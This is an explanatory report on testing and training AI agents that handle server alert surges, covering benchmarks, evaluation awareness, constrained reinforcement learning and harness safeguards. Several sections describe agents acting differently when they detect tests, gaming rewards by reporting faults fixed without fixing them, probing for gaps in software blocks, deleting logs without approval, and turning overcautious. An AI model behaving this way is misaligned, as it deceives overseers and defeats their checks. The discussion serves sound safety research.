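The number of alerts handled is a poor measure of how well an agent deals with a half-finished repair. Suppose the agent is moving data off a storage unit when an engineer reports that the unit works again. The agent should stop the move without undoing the rest of the night's work.

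*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that scores responses of this kind. In its 200 tasks, a main agent keeps working while subagents do parts of the job and send back results, some of them late, out of date or duplicated. Each task has one target event, and a contract hidden from the agent specifies what a correct response to that event involves. The right-hand column applies such a contract to the shop.

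| Part of the contract | In the shop |
|---|---|
| What the response must change | Stop moving data off the unit |
| What it must preserve | Servers that the agent has already returned to service |
| What it must avoid | Restarting the repaired unit |
| What it must check again | Whether the servers that timed out now respond |
| The outcome required at the end | Every server in service and no data lost |

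Half of the score is for the process (the average of whichever of the first four parts apply) and half is for the outcome. In one task, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept its original goals, but never properly checked the revision. The task prohibited no actions, so only three process parts applied, and the agent met two of them, for a process score of two thirds. The outcome was right, which brought the total to 83 out of 100. Later repairs can raise the outcome score, but a prohibited action still counts against the agent.

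The nine agents averaged between 19 and 45. Programs written with knowledge of the contracts scored 96 to 99, so the tasks were possible. The agents did worst when a subagent's report arrived twice, averaging 8.6. This is a bad sign for alert duty, where hundreds of alerts may repeat the same information, although the average includes zeros for runs that the agent ended before the duplicate arrived.

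All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one (26.0% on average) than when they arrived together at the end (29.7%). The subagents ran separately for each condition, so differences in their output could explain some of the gap.

Async-RBench doesn't test overload, because its controller adds at most one new result to each request and then lets the agent respond up to four times before releasing another, so results never pile up. But the controller solves a timing problem that an overload test would also have. If the engineer's message always came at minute 25, some agents would be halfway through the move and others wouldn't have started. A controller can hold the message until the move has begun. In an overload test, most alerts should arrive at fixed times, and only the few with contracts should wait until the agent reaches a certain point in its work.

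### Surges that the developer hasn't seen

A developer who knows what the surge looks like can prepare for only that surge. In *Diffusion-Based Stress Testing of Overload Monitoring for Resilient Emergency Cellular Networks*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how bad the results can be for an overload monitor. They trained a small neural network to flag overloaded areas of Milan's mobile network from counts of internet activity, and created surges by multiplying the activity in 40 of 81 areas by 43. On surges of the same kind, the monitor had an F1 score of 99.94%, a measure that combines the share of overloaded areas found with the share of alerts that are right.

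The monitor was then tested on surges two to five times the level of synthetic traffic resembling normal use. It raised no alerts, so its F1 score fell to zero. It still scored an overloaded area higher than a normal one about 89% of the time, but the scores no longer reached the fixed alert threshold of 0.5.

| Remedy | F1 score on the new surges |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Lower threshold | 67% |
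| Retraining on difficult surges | 86% |
| Retraining and a new threshold | 99% |

The new thresholds were set using the same data as the scores, so those two results are optimistic. The study used only three training runs, and the 86% figure varied widely between them. All the surges were artificial, and the new ones were much milder than the enormous surges the monitor was trained on. It would be unsurprising for the monitor to miss some of them, but it missed every one, a more serious failure that the original test did not reveal.

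The shop's harness could fail in the same way. If it switches to emergency rules at 25 alerts a minute, it will pass a test in which the rate jumps to 30 but do nothing when the rate climbs slowly to 15. The tester should vary the shape of the surge, using sudden jumps, gradual rises and repeated short bursts, and hide at least one shape and several event types from the developer.

The tester can also bias the result through the choice of tasks. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* says that its tasks had to be ones that an ordinary agent visibly failed, so that an improvement could show. Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for developing a method, but it exaggerates how often agents fail. Testers should therefore finalize the events in an overload test before anyone sees which agents struggle with them.

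### Agents that recognise the test

The agent may recognise that a simulated shop is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about being tested during a task or act differently because of it.

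An agent that recognizes the test could bias the result in either direction. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that detect a test sometimes try to pass it, and sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. The shop's agent might ask before every deletion because it expects someone to check, or delete freely because it thinks the logs are fake.

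Reading an agent's reasoning can't settle whether it knows it's being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code slightly differently in tests. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, but the difference in its code remained. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always put it into words. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5, the best agent in Async-RBench, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

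Evaluators already treat this as a serious limit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

An agent may behave better because it suspects a test, and comparing a surge run with a control run partly corrects for this. If suspicion improves its behavior a little in both runs, the comparison can still show a rise in violations during the surge. The comparison fails if suspicion keeps violations at zero in both runs, so finding no rise is weaker evidence than finding one. It also fails if the sudden flood of alerts itself makes the agent suspicious. The tester can check for that by giving records of completed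 surge and control runs to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test.

Using records of a real outage should make it harder for the agent to recognise the test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying real conversations with a new model writing the final reply. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. For agents, a second model imitated the tools, and when it had enough background material, the simulated sessions were almost impossible to tell from real ones.

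An operator could use OpenAI's method to replay an outage up to the moment when a disk fills and see whether the agent asks before deleting. This would take few resources and could measure violations at different queue lengths. It wouldn't measure triage or recovery, because the method mostly simulates a single response, and the history before it would come from whichever agent was running during the outage.

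*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. If this also holds for alert duty, giving the agent a job that a real organization would give it will help more than using lifelike server names.

The tester can also measure how recognising a test affects the agent by adding a line to some runs that says it is in a drill. If violations change sharply, the agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, and its results in the other runs may depend on whether it guessed that it was being tested.

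## Training and system design for safe behaviour under load

An overload test might show that the shop's agent opens alerts in order of arrival and deletes logs without asking once the queue is long. A developer can address either problem by training the model or changing the harness. Changing the harness suits the deletion problem, because a program can easily check whether an engineer has approved the deletion. It helps much less with ordering, because no simple program can identify which of 300 alerts matters most.

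### What to reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so the developer has to turn each aim into something a program can measure. If an agent happens to use one of the tricks in the third column below during training and its score goes up, it will use that trick more often, whether or not it planned to.

| Target | What the reward measures | How an agent could game it | Possible fix |
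|---|---|---|---|
| Order events by benefit | Value of events handled properly before their deadlines | Mark faults as fixed without fixing them | Check the machines, not the agent's report |
| Say what it dropped | Share of unhandled events that the agent lists | List every event as possibly unhandled | Deduct points for listed events that it did handle |
| Keep safety rules at any load | Violations per occasion on which a rule applied | Never open an alert to which a rule applies | Count those alerts as lost value |
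| Escalate selectively | Whether the engineer's answer improved the agent's plan, minus the engineer's time | Propose a bad plan for the engineer to correct | Score the original plan as well |
| Return to normal afterwards | Performance after the surge compared with before it | Work slowly before the surge | Compare with a control run that has no surge |

Developers can train the agent for the first target on the value score from the overload test, which avoids the problems of two simpler scores. The first is the share of accepted tasks that the agent completes, which would teach it to accept very little. An agent that accepts 10 of the 300 alerts and finishes them all scores 100%, while one that accepts 110 and finishes 100 scores 91%. The second divides the value of completed tasks by the value of everything that arrived. This removes the incentive to accept little, but even a perfect agent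 scores badly in a large surge.

### When to ask a busy engineer

The right number of questions depends on how many are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when a system should send a language model's answer to a human expert for review. The system knows how confident the model is and how long the expert's queue is. It should ask when

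(1 − h) × c > M

where h is the share of answers at that confidence level that are right, c is the cost of a wrong answer, and M is the full cost of adding a question to the queue, including the delay it causes to later questions.

Suppose the shop's engineer answers one question a minute, each minute of waiting loses 1 unit, and a wrong decision loses 50. If four questions are waiting and no more will come, a new one gets its answer after five minutes, for a loss of 5. The agent should ask if it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With 24 questions waiting, the loss from asking is 25, and the agent should ask only if its chance of being wrong is above 50%.

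The system also has to learn h while running, and it finds out whether the model was right only when it consults the expert. If the model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop consulting the expert at that level and never correct its overestimate of the model's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that guards against this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows. On medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the expert could keep up, but made a large difference when questions piled up.

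The shop shouldn't apply this calculation to its deletion rule. The calculation compares only acting and asking, so it eventually favours acting as the queue grows. The agent can also leave the disk warning alone until the engineer replies. The method is better suited to decisions that need no permission, such as whether a login looks suspicious. It also relies on the expert always being right, but an expert hurrying through a queue may make mistakes.

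### Capping violations

A fixed penalty for breaking a rule is hard to set, since one that works on a quiet night can be too small in a surge. Constrained training has the developer set a cap on violations instead, and the size of the penalty adjusts during training. The aim is to

maximise E[V] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the average over many runs, V is the value the agent delivers in a run, C is the number of violations in it, and d is the cap. During training, each run scores V − λC. The multiplier λ is the current penalty per violation, and after each batch of runs the training program updates it:

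λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d))

Here C̄ is the average number of violations per run in the batch, and η sets how fast the penalty changes. Suppose the penalty is 5 points, the cap is 0.01 violations per run, and η is 100. If a batch averages 0.06 violations per run, the penalty doubles to 10. It keeps rising while the agent exceeds the cap and falls when the agent is below it. In the earlier example, where a shortcut earned 6 points and drew a 5-point penalty, the penalty would soon pass 6 and the shortcut would no longer raise the agent's score.

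*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to GRPO, which Canale used to train a model to close alerts. GRPO divides each attempt's score by the spread of scores in its group. Girgis and colleagues found that if the developer subtracts the penalty before dividing, as is usual, changing one multiplier also changes the weight on everything else. They therefore scale value and violations separately and then combine them.

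The difference is largest for rare violations. If one run in a group of 16 breaks the rule, the standard deviation of the violation count is only 0.24. Adding the penalty before scaling makes the violation's influence shrink with that small spread. With separate scaling, that run's violation count is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so the model gets a strong signal from it.

Neither version helps if all 16 runs break the rule, because GRPO then has no difference in violations to learn from. This could easily happen in a severe surge early in training, which is a reason to start with mild surges.

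Girgis and colleagues tested their version on mathematics problems, a driving benchmark, and a grid game in which the agent must avoid lava and keep a battery charged. It kept closer to the caps, and its task performance was as good or better. None of these tests varied how fast events arrive, so they support the training method but don't show how it affects an overloaded agent.

If the cap is zero instead of 0.01, the penalty can only rise, because the average number of violations can't be below zero. The agent may then refuse to handle disk warnings at all.

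### Why surges need their own cap

An agent's average violation rate can stay within the cap even if most of its violations happen when it is overloaded. Suppose that 1,000 training runs each contain one disk warning, and 20 of them also contain a surge. The agent deletes without asking in 10 of those 20 runs and in none of the others. The average is 0.01 violations per run, which equals the cap, so the penalty does not change even though the agent breaks the rule in half of the runs with a surge.

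The remedy is to cap the two kinds of run separately:

maximise E[V] subject to E[C | quiet] ≤ d₁ and E[C | surge] ≤ d₂

Each cap has its own penalty multiplier. With both caps at 0.01, the surge runs are now at 50 times their cap, so their penalty rises until the agent keeps within it. The penalty on quiet nights can stay the same.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in chatbots, which it calls safety compensation. The researchers score each answer for harm during training, with negative numbers for safe answers. If one answer scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a cap of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. One experiment started with a model whose average was under the cap although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training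 with a cap on the average made it no safer, but training that penalised each unsafe answer, with no credit for safe ones, reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Counting violations, as the shop would, avoids the worst of this because a run without violations scores zero and can't cancel out a run that has them. But hundreds of quiet runs can still dilute the violations from a few surges.

Separate caps need plenty of surges in training. If one run in 50 has a surge, a batch of 200 contains about four, and the violation rate measured on those four will vary too much between batches to guide the penalty. Putting surges in half of all runs fixes that. It also makes a single cap limit surge violations more tightly, since a cap of 0.01 on the average violation rate would then allow at most 0.02 in surges. But a single penalty that is high enough for surges may make the agent overcautious on quiet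 nights.

The developer should define a surge by how fast events arrive, not by the length of the agent's queue. Otherwise, an agent whose cap is looser during a surge could loosen it by letting its queue grow.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the multiplier method keeps to a separate cap only on average across training. The version that the developer releases may exceed the cap, so it needs its own test.

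### Practising against a running clock

Most training pauses the environment while the model thinks, so the model never learns that thinking takes time. In November 2026, Schneider and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B, the small model that Canale also used, on versions of the arcade games Frogger and Snake that keep running while the model thinks. The games are much like the road-crossing and snake games that Wen and colleagues used, and time is again measured in tokens.

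The training has three parts:

1. The model practises in games that keep running, so it loses if it thinks for too long.
2. Each new state of the game goes into the model's text while it is still reasoning, so it can notice that a car has moved and change its mind.
3. The games start slow and speed up. The model has 1,600 tokens per step at first, and the allowance shrinks at regular intervals. To reach 50 tokens, it has to fall by about a fifth every 40 training updates.

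The table gives results on a Frogger task that was not part of training, at the fastest speed of 50 tokens per step. The player has to cross the road and come back.

| Training | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking before each move | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| All three parts | 19% | 12% | 69% |

The first model reasoned well but ran out of time. The second always moved in time, but often badly. Only the third learned to vary how long it reasoned. Across both games and all speeds, the full method beat the best method without real-time training by an average of 33% in reward on the kinds of task it had practised, and 55% on new ones. Wen and colleagues had proposed pairing a fast model with a slow one. Rebuilt with the same small model, that pairing got only 18% of the available reward on the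 new tasks.

Practice in games that kept running accounted for most of the gain. At the fastest speed in Snake, it raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Adding fresh observations raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85. On the new Snake task, the gradual speed-up raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.60.

This test is only loosely related. The games have no queue of waiting jobs and no safety rules, and the model is tiny by the standards of late 2026. The method also requires control over how fast the world moves, so the shop's developer would have to build a simulator. Still, the test suggests that a model can learn when to stop thinking, which it can't learn from a fixed limit.

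No published study appears to have trained an agent on bursts of competing events with different priorities. At least one benchmark, *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), covers interruptions. It tested six models on long website tasks during which a user added to, revised or withdrew the request. The models often kept working from outdated assumptions.

Some of this may not need training. Yakushev and colleagues built a framework that lets ordinary models run several lines of reasoning at once without further training. *Engagement Process* (2026) describes an office assistant that receives each email as it arrives, even while writing, and can switch to the email, postpone it or carry on with its work. The assistant balanced its main task against urgent emails better this way than when it checked the inbox at intervals. In the shop's surge, however, an alert would interrupt the agent every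 two seconds, so someone would have to decide which alerts the harness should pass on immediately and which it should not.

### Do drills and alarm programmes help people?

Hospitals have tried both remedies, training the staff and changing the alarms. The results are a human parallel, and they are modest.

*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) tested a laminated checklist placed under every monitor in one intensive care unit in Istanbul. It reminded nurses to check the monitor and its alarm limits, recognise the type of alarm and record what they did. After 15 days, average response times had fallen from 43 seconds to 35 for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium ones and from 13 to 10 for critical ones. Response times barely changed in three other units that had no checklist.

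The study covered 115 nurses but compared only four units, which were not randomly assigned. The unit with the checklist was already much faster with medium-priority alarms before the study began, at 36 seconds against 57. Several figures for the other units are also identical to the last decimal before and after, which is odd for two separate days of observation. A card under the monitor is also more like a rule that the harness keeps in the agent's context than like training.

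Training programmes often change the alarms as well as how staff respond to them. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which alarm fatigue fell after nurses were trained to manage alarms. The nurses also learned to set alarm limits for each patient, which reduced false alarms, so their fatigue may have fallen simply because they had fewer alarms.

*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications, only eight of which reported original work. Benefits varied, and combining several measures was not clearly better than using one. The review found little direct evidence on whether improvements last or whether staff watch patients any better with fewer alarms. The lack of evidence about how well staff watch patients is more worrying for the shop, because reducing alerts is useful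 only if the agent still catches the login.

The evidence on drills for mass-casualty incidents has a similar gap. Suda and colleagues include a trial in which seven trainee doctors practised triage in virtual reality and eight in an ordinary drill with simulated patients. The virtual reality group scored 3.55 out of 5 and the other group 3.47, so the two formats seem about equally good, but the trial had no group without a drill. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports that staff put 75.4% of patients in the right category during a full-scale exercise at a German hospital, but this figure can't show whether the exercise improved their triage.

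Developers can run an agent through thousands of simulated surges, far more than the full-scale exercises a hospital can hold, so they have a much better chance of finding out whether practice helps.

### Refusing work openly

A harness can limit how much work reaches the agent and tell the sender when it refuses something. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) for a program that sends requests to a language model run by another company. The program can't see inside the provider's servers or reorder requests once it has sent them, so it can only decide which requests to send, postpone or refuse.

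Yuan and colleagues tested a policy that combines the provider's load, the length of its own queue and recent delays into a single stress score. It starts postponing long requests at a score of 0.45, refuses very long ones at 0.65, and refuses long ones too at 0.80. It never refuses short requests. The researchers compared the policy with three others on a simulated provider under heavy load, with five runs of each.

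| Policy | Requests finished on time, per second | Refused per run | Postponed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the longest first | 4.3 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Treat all but short requests alike, mildly | 1.4 | 0 | 26.6 |
| Treat all but short requests alike, harshly | 3.9 | 17.0 | 9.8 |
| Refuse long requests before very long ones | 1.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The mild policy refused nothing and finished a third as much on time. The work it postponed stayed in the queue, and the program eventually had to deal with it. Refusing about five of the most resource-intensive requests avoided most of that backlog. The difference between the first and third policies is well within the variation between runs, and the harsh policy did slightly better when long requests made up more of the load. The results therefore support refusing some work early but don't show how much.

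The first policy also has a completion rate of 100%, although it refused several requests in each run. Refusals apparently don't count as failures. Rewarding an agent for the share of accepted tasks it completes has the same flaw. Reports that use this measure should also give the number of refusals.

The program needs an estimate of each request's length, but the estimate can be rough. The slowest 5% of short requests took at least 2.1 seconds without estimates and at least 0.36 seconds with them. Errors of up to 60% in the estimates made little difference when the mix of requests was balanced.

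The shop couldn't copy the ladder directly, because investigating the login might take a long time, and a rule that refuses the longest tasks first would refuse it. The harness should also account for the harm from refusing an alert. Refused alerts should go on a list for an engineer, because a failing disk can't resubmit a request as a customer can.

A limit on work in progress is even simpler, but it has to suit the agent. Zhu and colleagues ran a 30-job test three times with each agent, for a total of 90 jobs per agent. GPT-5.6-sol never held more than two jobs at once and finished 74. GLM-5.3 held one at a time and finished 11. Claude Opus 5 claimed all 90 and finished 88.

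### Grouping related alerts

Grouping related events could help the shop more than any refusal. If the harness has a map of which servers depend on which storage unit, it can combine all the timeouts caused by a failed unit into one item for the agent. In the mix of events suggested for the test, the failure and its 219 timeouts would become a single item, cutting the total from 300 items to 81. Over ten minutes that is about eight a minute, which is below the agent's capacity of ten.

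This depends on the map being right. A server that times out for some other reason would go unnoticed in the group, so the agent should test every member again after the repair. The harness should group alerts only by a known dependency. If it grouped them just because they arrived together, it could hide the login among the timeouts. Measurements of how grouping affects an overloaded agent are hard to find, and the closest published system traces only one alarm at a time to its cause.

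### Checks before costly actions

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles alarms at Amazon warehouse docks, where staff and robots sort packages and load them for delivery. A blocked conveyor can cause alarms across the whole dock within minutes. The agent follows a written procedure, a decision tree with 44 questions and 19 possible actions.

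Some questions ask whether a measurement has crossed a threshold, and others look for the underlying cause. A third group, called constraints, must be answered before the agent takes the most disruptive actions. For example, before the agent shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup, it has to establish either that the remaining robots can handle the load or that the faulty one makes so many errors that running it does more harm than stopping it. Because this safety check is a step in reaching the action, the agent doesn't have to remember it as a separate rule.

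The agent originally wrote new code to answer each question every time an alarm came in. Kujanpää and colleagues instead had a stronger model write a small program for each question in advance and test it against labelled cases. Having the agent call these programs cut the typical handling time by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. In a controlled comparison, letting the main agent call the programs directly, rather than through a helper agent, cut the typical time by a further 62%.

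Faster checks also reduce the incentive to skip them. In the shop, the agent handled 10 alerts a minute when it spent two seconds on checks for each alert, and 15 when it skipped them. If a ready-made program did the same checks in half a second, the agent could handle 13.3 alerts a minute with them, and skipping them would add fewer than two alerts a minute.

Most of the remaining errors came from the written procedure. When the stronger model wrote the programs, four of the 44 questions accounted for nearly all the failures, mostly because the procedure didn't specify how to handle missing or negative values or what period to average over. After the team added examples of the unusual cases and clarified the text, the chance that a newly written program passed every test case rose from 94.5% to 99.9%.

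A fixed check can also fail without any error in its code. One data source silently changed from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. A check that acts above 5% would then never trigger. In the warehouse, a separate monitoring agent noticed the shift.

The agent also practised working without some or all of its ready-made programs. In a quarter of its training examples none of the programs were available, and in the rest a quarter of them were missing at random. One of the models was then about as accurate with all the programs switched off (96.9%) as a version trained without them (97.2%). This is good evidence that a model can practise a fallback for missing tools, but it doesn't show the same for a surge of events.

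Since the change, the programs have run on more than 5,000 live alarms. Kujanpää and colleagues don't report how often a constraint stopped a costly action, or how the agent performs when many alarms arrive at once. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the procedure, which may itself be wrong.

### Trained judgement and software limits

A software limit stays just as strict when the queue grows, but it covers only the actions that someone anticipated. An agent that can't delete a log might compress it, move it to a machine that wipes its disk every night, or overwrite it with an empty file. A well-trained agent may recognise that these actions amount to deletion, but it may not, and training on simulated surges can't guarantee how it will behave in a real one.

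Training an agent to follow a rule reduces both the violations that get past software limits and the time the agent wastes on blocked attempts. Suppose a rule applies on 1,000 occasions and software blocks 95% of attempts to break it. An agent that tries to break the rule 300 times succeeds 15 times and is blocked 285 times. If training cuts the attempts to 20, one succeeds and 19 are blocked. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, likewise concludes that constrained training reduces both unsafe proposals and the need for software to step in.

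The arithmetic holds only if the trained agent's remaining attempts are no more likely to take a route that the software misses. Careless training could make such routes more likely. If the block is active during training and the agent is rewarded only for results, it gets rewards only from attempts that aren't blocked, so it learns to find the gaps. The developer can avoid this by counting a blocked attempt as a violation. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) goes further and proposes that only runs that stay within the limits should compete on usefulness, with the other runs used only as examples of what not to do.

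A simple rule can be hard to beat for deciding what to handle first. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) compared fixed scheduling rules with language-model control for self-driving cars that send computing tasks to nearby servers. Under a steady load, the best fixed rule was already close to optimal and the model added nothing. When a burst of safety-critical tasks arrived partway through, the model did modestly better than the rule. The test used a simulator, a small model and one kind of surge, but it still suggests a cautious arrangement for the shop. A fixed rule would order the alerts on ordinary nights, and the agent could override that order when something unusual arrived, but it couldn't bypass the approval that a deletion needs.
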